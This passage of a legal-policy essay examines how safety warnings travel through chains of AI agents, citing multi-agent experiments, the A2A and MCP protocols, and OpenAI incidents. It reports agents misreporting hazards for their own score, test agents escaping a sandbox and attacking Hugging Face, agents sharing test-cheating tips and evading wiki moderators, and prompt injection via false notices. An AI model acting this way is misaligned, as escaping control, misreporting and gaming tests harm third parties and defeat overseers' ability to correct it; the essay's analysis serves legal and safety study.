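The study tested only indirectly whether agents pass warnings on. It counted a message asking another agent to correct the program as an attempted fix, so the data do not separate agents that warned from agents that made the repair themselves. The agents also had to discover the danger, whereas a supplier's notice would tell them about it and in effect do steps 1 and 2 for them. But most of the explained gap appeared at step 3, when an agent had to act. If the model developer in the hospital example sent its notice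 to a builder's team of agents, each agent might read it and leave whichever agent writes the orders to deal with the dropped concentrations.

### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to bring the teams up to the level of a single agent. The most successful remedies used a safety lead, a safety document or both. The safety lead was a coder whom the project manager made responsible for the whole program's safety and who could change any file. The safety document, which the project manager wrote and gave to every coder before they started, set out the safety requirements for the whole system.

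The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
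| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

Only the document and the lead together worked reliably. The lead alone was the next most effective, but it did not help Opus 4.1. The document alone usually helped less. It did not lead agents to test the program more often or find more harm, and the researchers infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own module. The document is the remedy most like a general safety notice, so these results suggest that such a notice has some value but works better when one agent is responsible for acting on it.

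A group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but did not help Opus 4.6. The researchers also tried having agents criticise one another's work, by giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, or having the project manager review everything. This did not reliably close the gap either, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

Two other failed fixes are particularly relevant to a duty to warn. In one, the instructions made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The other required any coder with a safety concern to report it to the project manager, who would decide what to do. Neither closed the gap on the sepsis task. The second is a small-scale version of a duty to warn an intermediary. One likely reason it failed is that in most of the ordinary runs, no agent had seen the danger, so none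 could report it.

The document and the lead together were also the most reliable remedy on the news task, though with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below the single agent. The lead alone added less than 2 points on average. For the consulting proposals, the researchers appointed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, with authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

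This is fairly good evidence for naming a safety lead inside one company's team. It is harder to apply to a chain of companies, because the safety lead could rewrite any coder's work, but a hospital's agent cannot rewrite a wholesaler's software. The nearest equivalent may be a contract that lets one agent hold an order until the missing information arrives. Nobody has tested whether such a contract would work as well as a safety lead.

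### Information that changes at a hand-off

A warning can also arrive with its meaning changed. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) defined thirteen risks that arise when agents in an organisation work together, and tested five of them in simulated office workflows. They used models from seven developers, but generally used the same model for all the roles under test in a run. Each simulation represented a single organisation.

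One simulation began with a meeting about an 18 per cent discount for a customer. A finance manager was personally inclined to support it, but only a pricing committee could approve it, and nobody had asked the committee. One agent summarised the meeting. Other agents, which never saw the transcript, used the summary to update the customer's record, forecast sales and draft an email to the customer. A sales agent then decided whether to send it.

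In 38 of 150 runs, the email sent to the customer misstated whether the committee had approved the discount or received a request for it. The rate varied by model, from 1 in 15 runs to 9 in 15. Uncertainty was usually the first detail lost. Of 146 first summaries, 137 dropped the signs that the manager's opinion was tentative, although almost all stated the scope of the request correctly. Safety warnings often depend on qualifications like these. "The model drops the concentration from some orders, so check each one" could easily become "the model has a known formatting issue".

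Agents most often got the decision's status wrong in the customer record. Its status field allowed only four values, none of which meant "one manager likes this but nobody has approved it", and its notes field was limited to 200 characters. Adding four more fields did not reduce the number of misleading emails, which went from 9 in 30 to 12 in 30, though that difference could be due to chance. Adding fields evidently does not guarantee that agents will fill them in correctly, though how protocols for agents should represent a warning is a separate question.

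Giving the agents the right answer was not enough to prevent misleading emails either. When Ma and colleagues made the workflow check with the approver, the approver was involved in 29 of 30 runs, but 7 misleading emails still went out. In 50 runs, the customer record and the meeting summary conflicted about the discount. The agent combining them chose the more definite version 41 times and never pointed out the contradiction.

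The same experiment could give some support to a supplier's defense. Errors appeared at some hand-off in 96 runs, and in 60 of those runs later agents stopped them before they reached the customer. The sales agent's decision whether to send the email accounted for 35 of these 60.

Ma and colleagues came closest to tracking a warning in a simulation where one agent reviewed a contract for problems and an orchestrating agent summarised the review for an approver. In 123 of 240 runs, the summary mentioned risk but omitted who had identified it and their qualifications. The reviewer's identity reached the approver in only 9 runs, partly because the summary template had no field for it. Without these details, an approver who is told of a risk can't tell whether a legal specialist or a generalist raised it, or whom to ask about it.

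Agents can pass information on very reliably when it answers a question. In another simulation, an assistant asked a specialist agent about a planning matter on an employee's behalf, and the specialist often included confidential details that the employee had no right to see. The assistant passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures. This breached confidentiality, but it shows that information isn't necessarily lost at each hand-off. A warning is more likely to be lost because the person at the end of the chain usually hasn't asked for it.

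Ma and colleagues also examined records of agent teams that other researchers had built. In one, an agent reported that it could not yet run a test because some software still needed installing, but it included the output it expected. The planning agent received this warning, which was adequate, but treated the prediction as a real result and declared the program verified.

False reassurance can also spread. In a simulation of a payment system failure, one agent wrongly blamed an outside vendor, and a second agent, the reviewer, decided what to publish. The reviewer repeated the false claim in 20 per cent of runs when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, but in under 2 per cent when it came from an intern. Reviewers also opened fewer records when the vice-president made the claim. The first agent always ran on an OpenAI model and the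 reviewers ran on ten different models, so this experiment did mix developers' models, though within one imaginary company. A model developer's assurance that it has fixed a fault might discourage checking in the same way.

### Missing dissent and checks that nobody owns

Ma and colleagues did not test eight of the risks they defined, including the three most like a lost warning, so there are no rates for those three. In the first, a dissenting opinion disappears from the final record. In their example, a security reviewer objects to a product launch, but the approval describes the decision as unanimous. In the second, a necessary check has no clear owner. For example, procurement, legal and finance pass a difficult contract back and forth, and the approvers sign it although nobody has done the review. In the third, one agent has evidence that a later agent never receives, and nothing shows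 that it is missing.

Other experiments give partial evidence on the first two. The sepsis teams resemble the contract example, since each coder finished its module but often nobody tested the whole program. The evidence on dissent comes from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a news service where some agents collected popular stories quickly and others verified them slowly. The majority could outweigh the experts over repeated rounds of discussion, even when the agent chairing the discussion initially sided with the experts.

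### Agents that withhold information or do not ask

Huang and colleagues also tested an agent with a reason to misreport. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points, with negative values marking hazards. Only the first drone could see the values, so the second depended on its reports. Each drone's main goal was a high team score, and its secondary goal was a high individual score.

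The first drone made 128 reports, 72 of them false, and all eight runs included some false reports. Most of the errors were small. For example, the drone would report a square worth 2 as worth 1, which steered the second drone away and left the better square for the first. In one recorded round, the first drone reported a hazard as worth 1.

This comes closer to a withheld warning than anything in the other studies. However, the researchers designed the scoring to tempt the drone to misreport and used it in every run, so the results do not show how often the drone would have misreported without that temptation. The results are most relevant to an intermediary with something to lose. A builder's sales agent told to keep customers, for example, has a similar reason to describe a serious fault as minor.

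An intermediary can also tone down bad news without any private incentive. In a simulated trading firm, an analyst agent passed market news to a planner, which told a third agent what to trade. The user had given all three a bad instruction, such as never to sell. The system's main goal was to protect the user's money, and the news increasingly showed that following the instruction would lose it. The agents changed course early in only 1 of 12 runs. Among other problems, the analyst sometimes reported pessimistic news as neutral.

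The hospital example also raises the question of whether the wholesaler's agent would ask about a visible gap in the order it receives. Huang and colleagues gave ambiguous travel and trading requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model asked what the user meant when it worked alone. When it was part of a chain, it never asked in any of the four scenarios, which the researchers ran three times each. In one, it chose one of the many places called Springfield without asking. The agents' instructions did not mention asking questions, and the model is old, so a current agent with better instructions might do much better.

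Newer models in the experiments by Ma and colleagues were not much more likely to ask questions, though. The specialist agent that disclosed confidential details had a channel for questions, and could have asked who wanted the details and what that person was allowed to see. It used the channel in only 6 of 90 runs, and never to ask about either.

### Hidden coordinators

The title of Fukui (2026), *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, suggests that a hidden orchestrating agent makes other agents less likely to protect people, but the experiment is weaker evidence of that than it sounds. Groups of five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, discussed a disturbing scenario in which an automated system made increasingly coercive demands. Some groups had a visible leader, some had a coordinator that secretly edited messages, and some had neither.

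Fukui measured protective behaviour by counting protective words. When the agents had extensive ethical instructions, the ordinary members used an average of 24 such words with a hidden coordinator, 26 with a visible leader and 31 with neither. The counts do not measure whether an agent told another about a danger or whether the other agent did anything about it.

In a second task, similar groups reviewed a software specification containing a contradiction, a security flaw and a privacy problem. They found each of the three in at least 98 per cent of 125 runs, whatever the team structure. The scoring relied on keywords, and groups reviewing a clean specification also used many of the privacy words, so the result is more convincing for the contradiction and the security flaw. Groups did much worse in small pilots with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, where the share of runs in which they found any error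 fell from 89 per cent in the first pilot to 11 per cent in the third. Neither task tested whether a warning survives several hand-offs, but the difference between the models is a reason not to assume that one model's results apply to another.

### Could a supplier rely on an agent to warn?

Suppose the developer in the hospital example sends its notice only to the builder's agent, which is supposed to tell the hospitals. The agent does not, and a patient receives an overdose. Under *Webb*, the developer would have to prove that it actually and reasonably relied on this arrangement.

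The developer could fairly object that the sepsis and news tasks forced agents to choose between safety and another goal, while forwarding a notice about missing concentrations requires giving up almost nothing. It could add that the studies did not compare agents with busy employees, the alternative a court would care about. Foremen and salesmen have also failed to pass on warnings.

The patient's lawyer would reply that the developer should have known about this research. *Borel* held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, and an expert on AI agents in late 2026 would know that teams can behave less safely than their members alone. Anthropic would find it particularly hard to deny knowing this, since two of its researchers co-wrote *Aligning AI Teams*. So a developer probably could not justify its reliance by showing that the builder's agent used a model with an excellent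 safety record. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another, so even a team's good results on one task don't reliably predict its results on the next.

Testing the particular chain would give better evidence. The developer and builder could send realistic test notices through it and check whether each hospital's system started rejecting incomplete orders. Thirty successes in a row would be reasonable evidence that the chain works more than 90 per cent of the time, because a chain that worked only 90 per cent of the time would have about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of producing that result. Ten successes in a row would be much weaker evidence, because the same chain would produce them about 35 per cent of the time.

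The developer's case would also be stronger if the builder had made one agent responsible for safety notices and given it the power to stop orders. Judging by the sepsis teams, telling every agent to take safety seriously would add little. The companies would need to repeat the test whenever one of them changed its model, because appointing a safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 38 percentage points with Opus 4.6 but made no difference with Opus 4.1.

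## Agent protocols: what warnings they can carry

AI agents built by different companies need shared rules, called protocols, for exchanging messages. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent pass a task to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, such as a drug database or an ordering system. Google released A2A in April 2025. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

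Neither protocol has a dedicated field for a warning like "this model sometimes drops the concentration", although both have places where a builder could write one. They don't cover the connection between an agent and the model it runs on, so in the hospital example, the model developer's notice would have to reach the builder some other way, such as by email. The protocols matter for warnings between the hospital and the wholesaler.

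### What an A2A agent card contains

An agent card is a public file that describes an agent and how to send it work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every card to give the agent's name, description, version and skills, along with technical details such as its web address. A link to documentation and a digital signature are optional.

The card has no field for limitations or dangers. A builder could mention them in the description of the agent or one of its skills, but has a commercial reason not to. Other agents read the list of skills when deciding where to send work, so Ghumare calls the examples in it "closer to product copy than to documentation".

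An agent that sends work has to read enough of the card to connect, but it does not have to read the description or confirm that it has. An engineer can also copy the card into the agent's settings, and the agent may then never fetch the current version.

A builder has more control with a required extension. Extensions add features or data to the basic protocol, and if the card marks one as required, any agent that does not declare support for it gets an error. A wholesaler could use one to require a concentration in every medicine order. It would suit a plain notice less well, because builders are not supposed to mark an extension as required if it only carries data.

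A2A has no way to announce that a card has changed. Its push notifications only report progress on a task. Agents may keep a copy of a card for as long as its publisher suggests, and they learn of a new warning when they next fetch the card. Suppose the wholesaler adds a warning that its agent fills in missing strengths, but the hospital's agent keeps its old copy for a week. If the hospital sends fifty medicine orders a day and 1 in 400 lacks a concentration, there is about a 58 per cent chance that it sends at least one such order that week.

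Also, only agents that accept work are required to have a card, so the wholesaler may have none for the hospital's agent. In that case, any warning about the hospital's orders would have to go in the messages. But the specification forbids treating messages as "a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". An agent that loses its connection may miss some updates, and the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in the task's history.

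### What an MCP tool description contains

An MCP tool has a name, an optional description in ordinary language, and a list of the inputs it accepts. The description helps the model understand the tool, so it is the natural place for a warning. The schema of the Model Context Protocol also defines four yes-or-no hints:

- whether the tool only reads data
- whether it might destroy something
- whether an agent can safely repeat the same request
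- whether the tool deals with the outside world.

A wholesaler could answer all four correctly for its ordering tool without revealing what the tool does with a missing concentration.

The hints may also be false, since a dishonest supplier could label a file-deleting tool as read-only. The client (the program that connects the agent to the tool) must therefore not rely on hints from sources it doesn't trust. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in March that clients commonly used the hints to decide whether to ask a person for approval, but that none showed them in the approval request. They added that developers of autonomous agents tend to treat such requests as friction.

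MCP handles changes somewhat better than A2A. A client can subscribe to notifications that a supplier's list of tools has changed, and the supplier must not notify clients that haven't subscribed. A client without a subscription can keep its copy of the list for a period the supplier suggests. If that period is an hour, the hospital places only about two medicine orders before it can see a new warning.

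In July 2026, a new version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening exchange between client and supplier. Each request is now self-contained, and a client can use a tool without first asking what the supplier offers. This makes services easier to run, but suppliers lose a chance to show every client a warning. The same version began phasing out the protocol's log messages, which suppliers could grade from "debug" up to "emergency".

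### The medicine warning at the hand-off

The table shows where different versions of the medicine warning could go.

| Warning | Where it could go | How it could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent sometimes omits the concentration. Do not fill an order without one." | A2A message from the hospital's agent | The wholesaler's agent ignores a field it does not recognise |
| "This agent fills in a missing strength with the best-selling one." | The wholesaler's A2A card | The hospital's agent uses an old copy of the card |
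| The same warning about an ordering tool | MCP tool description | The model overlooks it, and the pharmacist never sees it |
| "No strength stated. Filled as 10 mg/ml." | Result that the wholesaler's MCP tool returns, marked as important and meant for the user | The client disregards the marking, or nobody reads the results of routine orders |

Software between the two agents can also remove a warning. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a gateway that can allow, strip or reject individual A2A extensions. A hospital that strips unfamiliar extensions for security would lose any warning they contained. The gateway can also reject requests that lack a particular extension, so a company could use it to enforce a standard warning format.

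The receiving agent might not be running when a warning is sent. In an internet draft from August 2026, Chapman proposes that the sender of an A2A message should then get a machine-readable error, "agent_asleep". With this error, the sender could at least detect that the warning had not been delivered.

In this example, a required input would probably help more than any of the warnings in the table. The wholesaler could make the concentration a required field in its MCP ordering tool, so that an order without it returns an error and the hospital's agent can correct the order. With A2A, the wholesaler's agent could pause the task and ask for the concentration. With either method, the hospital's agent might still make up a plausible concentration. The hospital could reduce that risk by having a simple program compare the final order with the pharmacist's original request.

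### When only the hospital's agent has read the warning

A warning may reach the hospital's AI agent without any person at the hospital seeing it. Whether the hospital has then been warned depends partly on imputed knowledge, which is knowledge the law attributes to a person or company because its representative has it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an employee's knowledge is generally imputed to the company if it is material to the employee's duties. If a wholesaler phones the hospital's purchasing manager about a contaminated batch, for example, the hospital cannot defend itself by saying that the manager told nobody.

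This rule exists mainly because employees have a duty to pass on important information and because a company should not be able to avoid knowing things by acting through other people. The second reason applies fairly well to AI agents, but the first does not, because software has no legal duties. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense.

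It is also hard to say what an AI agent "knows". A purchasing manager who hears about a contaminated batch will usually remember it the next day, but an agent might process the warning during one order and start the next without it. If the agent runs on the developer's servers and the developer sends a notice only to the agent, the developer would be claiming to have warned the hospital by sending text to its own model.

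A message to a company's software may be more like a letter in its postbox than a conversation with an employee. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a company can receive an electronic record in a transaction even if no individual is aware of it. An automatic acknowledgement proves that the record was received, but not that its content arrived intact, and a warning can be received and still be inadequate.

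Courts have considered what a company knows when its software acts alone, though not in a warning case. In April 2017, a failure at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led software run by a trading firm, B2C2, to sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the traders on the other side had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But B2C2's software had traded automatically, so nobody at the firm knew about the trades at the time.

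The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) therefore looked at the programmer's knowledge. On their test, as the Robotics Law Journal (2020) summarised it, B2C2 had the necessary knowledge if its programmer

1. knew or should have known that only somebody who was mistaken would ever accept the software's offer, and
2. was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

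The Court of Appeal considered the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the trade, whereas the trial court had considered only his knowledge at the time of programming, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that a programmer or user who learned of a possible mistake later, and let the software run in order to exploit it, would also have the necessary knowledge. The programmer at B2C2, which won the case, had instead sent an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which Asia Law Network cites as evidence of his good faith.

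Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Under that test, it does not matter what the programmer had in mind, or when.

The two approaches lead to different results if the hospital's agent receives a warning at two in the morning and sends a faulty order at three. By analogy with the majority's approach, the hospital probably did not know of the fault, because neither the agent's programmers nor anyone at the hospital had seen the warning. By analogy with Mance's, a court would ask what a reasonable person with both the warning and the order would have realised, and that person would have realised that the order needed a concentration.

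Mance's approach seems better suited to AI agents. The trading software was deterministic (it always responded to the same inputs in the same way), so its programmer had in effect decided in advance what it would do. The builder of an AI agent has not decided how it will respond to most of the messages it will receive. The majority's approach could also help a hospital that arranged for nobody to read warnings, although the "should know" standard in warning cases would limit that advantage. However, *Quoine* is only a loose guide because it is a Singapore decision about when a contract is valid.

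Treating the hospital as warned would help the patient sue the hospital. It would help the developer less, because the developer would still have to prove reasonable reliance under *Webb*. Much may depend on who chose the agent to receive warnings. If the hospital instructed suppliers by contract to send safety notices to the agent, it could hardly object that they did. If the developer chose the agent because it was easiest to contact, a court would have good reason to find the warning inadequate.

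### A warning format for agents

Companies could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a standard format for warnings. The table shows one possible design, with the medicine fault as an example.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The model developer, with its digital signature |
| Number and date | Notice 18, 2 March |
| Affected versions | Model versions 4.1 to 4.3, when writing orders to other agents |
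| Danger | Omits the concentration from about 1 medicine order in 400, which could cause an overdose |
| Action required | Check the final message and reject any medicine order without a concentration |
| Acknowledgement | "Received" within an hour, then "fixed" or "not affected" within a day |
| Escalation | Phone the hospital's chief pharmacist if neither reply arrives |
| Log | Who received the notice at each hand-off, when, and what they did |

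The warning should be in its own structured field, so that an ordinary program can copy it exactly. Agents usually dropped the signs of uncertainty when they summarised meetings in the office simulations. A digital signature would reveal any change to the wording, even if the warning had passed through an untrusted company. It would not reveal that a company had failed to forward the warning, but the numbering on the notices would help with that, because a hospital that received notices 17 and 19 would know to ask for notice 18.

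The affected versions are hard to fill in because an A2A card gives the version of the agent, not of the model inside it, and the protocol is designed to let builders keep an agent's inner workings private. The hospital may therefore not know whether its agent uses model version 4.2. The builder would have to add its own product's version numbers before forwarding the notice.

The required action makes the warning useful to a program. When somebody proposes a new hint for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the protocol's maintainers ask what a client would do differently because of it. "AI can make mistakes" would fail that test because it gives the client no action to take.

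An automatic "received" is weak evidence that anybody has dealt with the danger. A2A already requires this kind of acknowledgement, because a server that receives a push notification must reply with a success code. The second reply, "fixed", should be sent only after a test in which the hospital's system rejects an incomplete order. It would then be much better evidence than "received" if the developer later had to justify relying on the reply.

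The experiments with sepsis software support giving one named person or agent responsibility for a warning. A2A could help a warning reach that person, because it lets an agent pause a task until it gets authorisation. If the agent that assigned the task cannot authorise it, that agent can pause its own task and pass the request further back along the chain. The wholesaler's agent could hold a doubtful order until the request reached the pharmacist.

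Companies could test the format without waiting for either protocol to change. In A2A, they could add it as an extension and make the extension compulsory where the format requires an order to include a concentration. In MCP, they could use a custom field, which is how the maintainers suggest testing new ideas. But widely used clients ignore custom fields they do not recognise, so at first the format would work only between companies that had agreed to use it.

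### Too many warnings, false warnings and leaks

The courts' worry about excessive warnings applies to this design too, because warnings that take no effort to send will be numerous. Software can filter them before a person sees them. Suppose a developer issues 300 notices a year, of which 20 concern model versions that the hospital uses and 3 of those concern ordering. A program could compare the notices with the hospital's list of software and show the pharmacist only those 3. But the filter would depend on accurate version numbers, and one mistake in them could hide the notice about concentrations.

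False warnings are a more serious problem. Models tend to follow instructions in the text they read, and they can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. For this reason, the second part of the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A advises builders to treat even an agent card as untrusted input. An attacker could send the hospital's agent a false notice that its usual wholesaler's stock is contaminated, with instructions to send its recent orders to a different company.

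An agent is vulnerable to this kind of data theft if it can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A hospital's ordering agent meets all three conditions. It would be safer to have the notices processed by a separate program with no access to the orders and no way to contact other companies. That program could choose only from a short list of cautious actions, such as holding an order or calling the pharmacist.

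Signatures would also help by proving who sent each warning, so the hospital could ignore notices from companies it does not know. But a signed warning can still be false. Even a false notice that only holds orders could leave a hospital short of medicine, so a person would need to review each hold quickly.

A complete record of every hand-off, like the one Anita Srinivasan proposed, could reveal what a hospital buys, what it pays and sometimes whom it is treating. The shared log could instead contain only the notice number, the companies, the times and a digital fingerprint of each message, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. The hospital and the wholesaler would keep the orders themselves, as they already do, and a court could later check them against the fingerprints.

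Orders are predictable, so an outsider might still work out what a fingerprint stands for by trying every common medicine and strength, unless the program adds some random data first. The log would also show who does business with whom. A builder that does not want the developer to see its customer list could keep its own part of the log and disclose it only after an accident. Until then, the developer would have to take the builder's word that the hospitals had received the warning.

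### Work on identity and logging

An acknowledgement is of little use if nobody can tell who sent it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients and suppliers report their own software names, and the protocol warns against relying on these names for security decisions. A2A requires each request to carry credentials if the receiving agent's card calls for them, but those credentials identify only the next agent in the chain.

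The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this problem, and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a related draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), proposes a project on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. NIST (2026) asked for comments on these subjects and on auditing, malicious instructions and "non-repudiation", which means proof that prevents a party from later denying what it did. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session listed for November.

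The companies behind the protocols are also discussing changes to MCP's hints, in a group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic. The group is considering whether to attach hints to a tool's results as well as to its description. Hints on results would suit a warning that the wholesaler had guessed a strength, since it guesses only after the order arrives.

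Non-repudiation would make it hard for the hospital to deny that its agent had acknowledged notice 18. The patient's lawyer would still have to show that someone at the hospital knew about the notice, or that the agent's acknowledgement was enough.

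## Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic: warning people outside the chain

In the hospital example, the model developer knew about the dropped concentrations from the start. Developers also discover faults after customers have begun using a model, and the people in danger may have no contract with anyone in the chain. Three recent episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic show how long it can take for the people affected to learn of a problem. As far as is known, no court has decided whether either company should have warned anyone sooner.

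### The post-sale duty to warn

Suppose a new test reveals the fault six months after the hospital starts using its agent. The post-sale duty to warn covers dangers that a seller discovers after supplying a product. Under § 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller is liable for harm to people or property if it gave no later warning and a reasonable seller would have given one. A reasonable seller would warn if

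1. it knows or reasonably should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm,
2. it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk,
3. it can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it, and
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The developer easily meets these conditions for the agent builder, which has an account with the developer. It may not meet the second condition for the hospital if only the builder knows who its customers are. Some states do not accept the duty. Illinois courts, for example, generally refuse to impose it when the danger was first discovered after the sale.

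Telling an intermediary may not be enough after a sale either. General Motors learned that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail, and told its dealers to repair them when owners brought the cars in, but did not tell the owners. A mechanic at a dealership was injured when a colleague forgot that a customer's brakes had failed and drove the car into him. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), Michigan's Supreme Court held that the company had a duty to warn promptly once it knew of a hidden defect that endangered life.

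Section 10 applies to companies that sell or distribute products, so it fits badly when a company's own agents harm a stranger during a test. An older rule, § 321 of the Second Restatement, fits better. Someone who realises, or should realise, that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if they had no reason to expect the risk when they acted. For example, a lorry driver who notices that part of the load has fallen onto the road must take reasonable care to prevent a crash. But the rule covers physical harm, and agents that escape from a test are more likely to take data or waste people's time.

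### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published through METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the fullest account of what the company knew, and when, is its own technical report on the incident, which is the source of the dates below.

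| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents that are using an internal software service as a message board. They advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that somebody has taken administrator-level control of the service. They shut it down and report a flaw to its developer, JFrog |
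| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face. It concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and says so |
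| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face learned who was responsible a week after the break-in ended. By then it had contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. The notice was still of some use, because Hugging Face had not known which model the agents ran on and OpenAI had records of what they had done.

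To prevent harm, a warning would have had to arrive by about 10 July. That day, an agent posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the message board, and the first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems came on 11 July. If someone at OpenAI had been reading the board and had warned Hugging Face, the company might have had a day to cancel those credentials.

It is disputed whether OpenAI should have known by then. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks, and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not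 grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

The early signs seem a stronger reason to stop the tests than to warn Hugging Face in particular. The damage staff had found by 6 July was to OpenAI's own systems. Agents had also used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, and if anyone noticed at the time, that would have been a good reason to contact Hugging Face. But unlike an asbestos supplier whose pipe is already in a warehouse, a company that controls dangerous agents can do better than warn people about them, because it can switch them off.

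OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog within about a day of discovering the damage. Security researchers have a well-established custom, called responsible disclosure, of privately telling a program's developer about a flaw so that the developer can fix it. There is no equally settled custom for a company that suspects its own agents of attacking somebody else. JFrog was also one of OpenAI's suppliers, whereas Hugging Face had no part in the test.

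The agents also used accounts on other services. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had found four such accounts, each on a different service, and was notifying the services' owners directly. This looks like reasonable reliance on an intermediary, for much the same reason as in the ski-binding case. A service knows who holds each account and can lock it, whereas OpenAI may have had only a username and password. Similarly, Hugging Face was better placed than OpenAI to contact the customers behind the five datasets the agents accessed.

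If Hugging Face sued for a failure to warn, the economic loss rule would probably be its main obstacle, because the cost of rebuilding servers and replacing credentials is a financial loss without physical injury. Hugging Face might have a better claim under its terms of use, since OpenAI was its customer.

### What OpenAI disclosed about other incidents

California bases its lawsuit against OpenAI on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, not on a duty to warn Hugging Face. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged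 cybersecurity failures*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The gap between 80 and 27 does not prove that OpenAI left affected companies uninformed, because it could have told them privately and some incidents may have affected nobody outside OpenAI. An episode on a German programming wiki is more troubling evidence about disclosure. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used the wiki's pages to exchange tips on cheating in tests, making more than 15,000 edits. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI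 confirmed the episode only after Reuters revealed it in September. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

In its defence, OpenAI said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and that it was writing a voluntary framework. The lack of a standard may explain why it did not tell the public, but it is a weaker explanation for not telling the wiki's moderators, whom OpenAI could have emailed privately without one. The moderators were already cleaning up after the agents and could have used a list of the accounts involved.

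### The false tip to Philadelphia police

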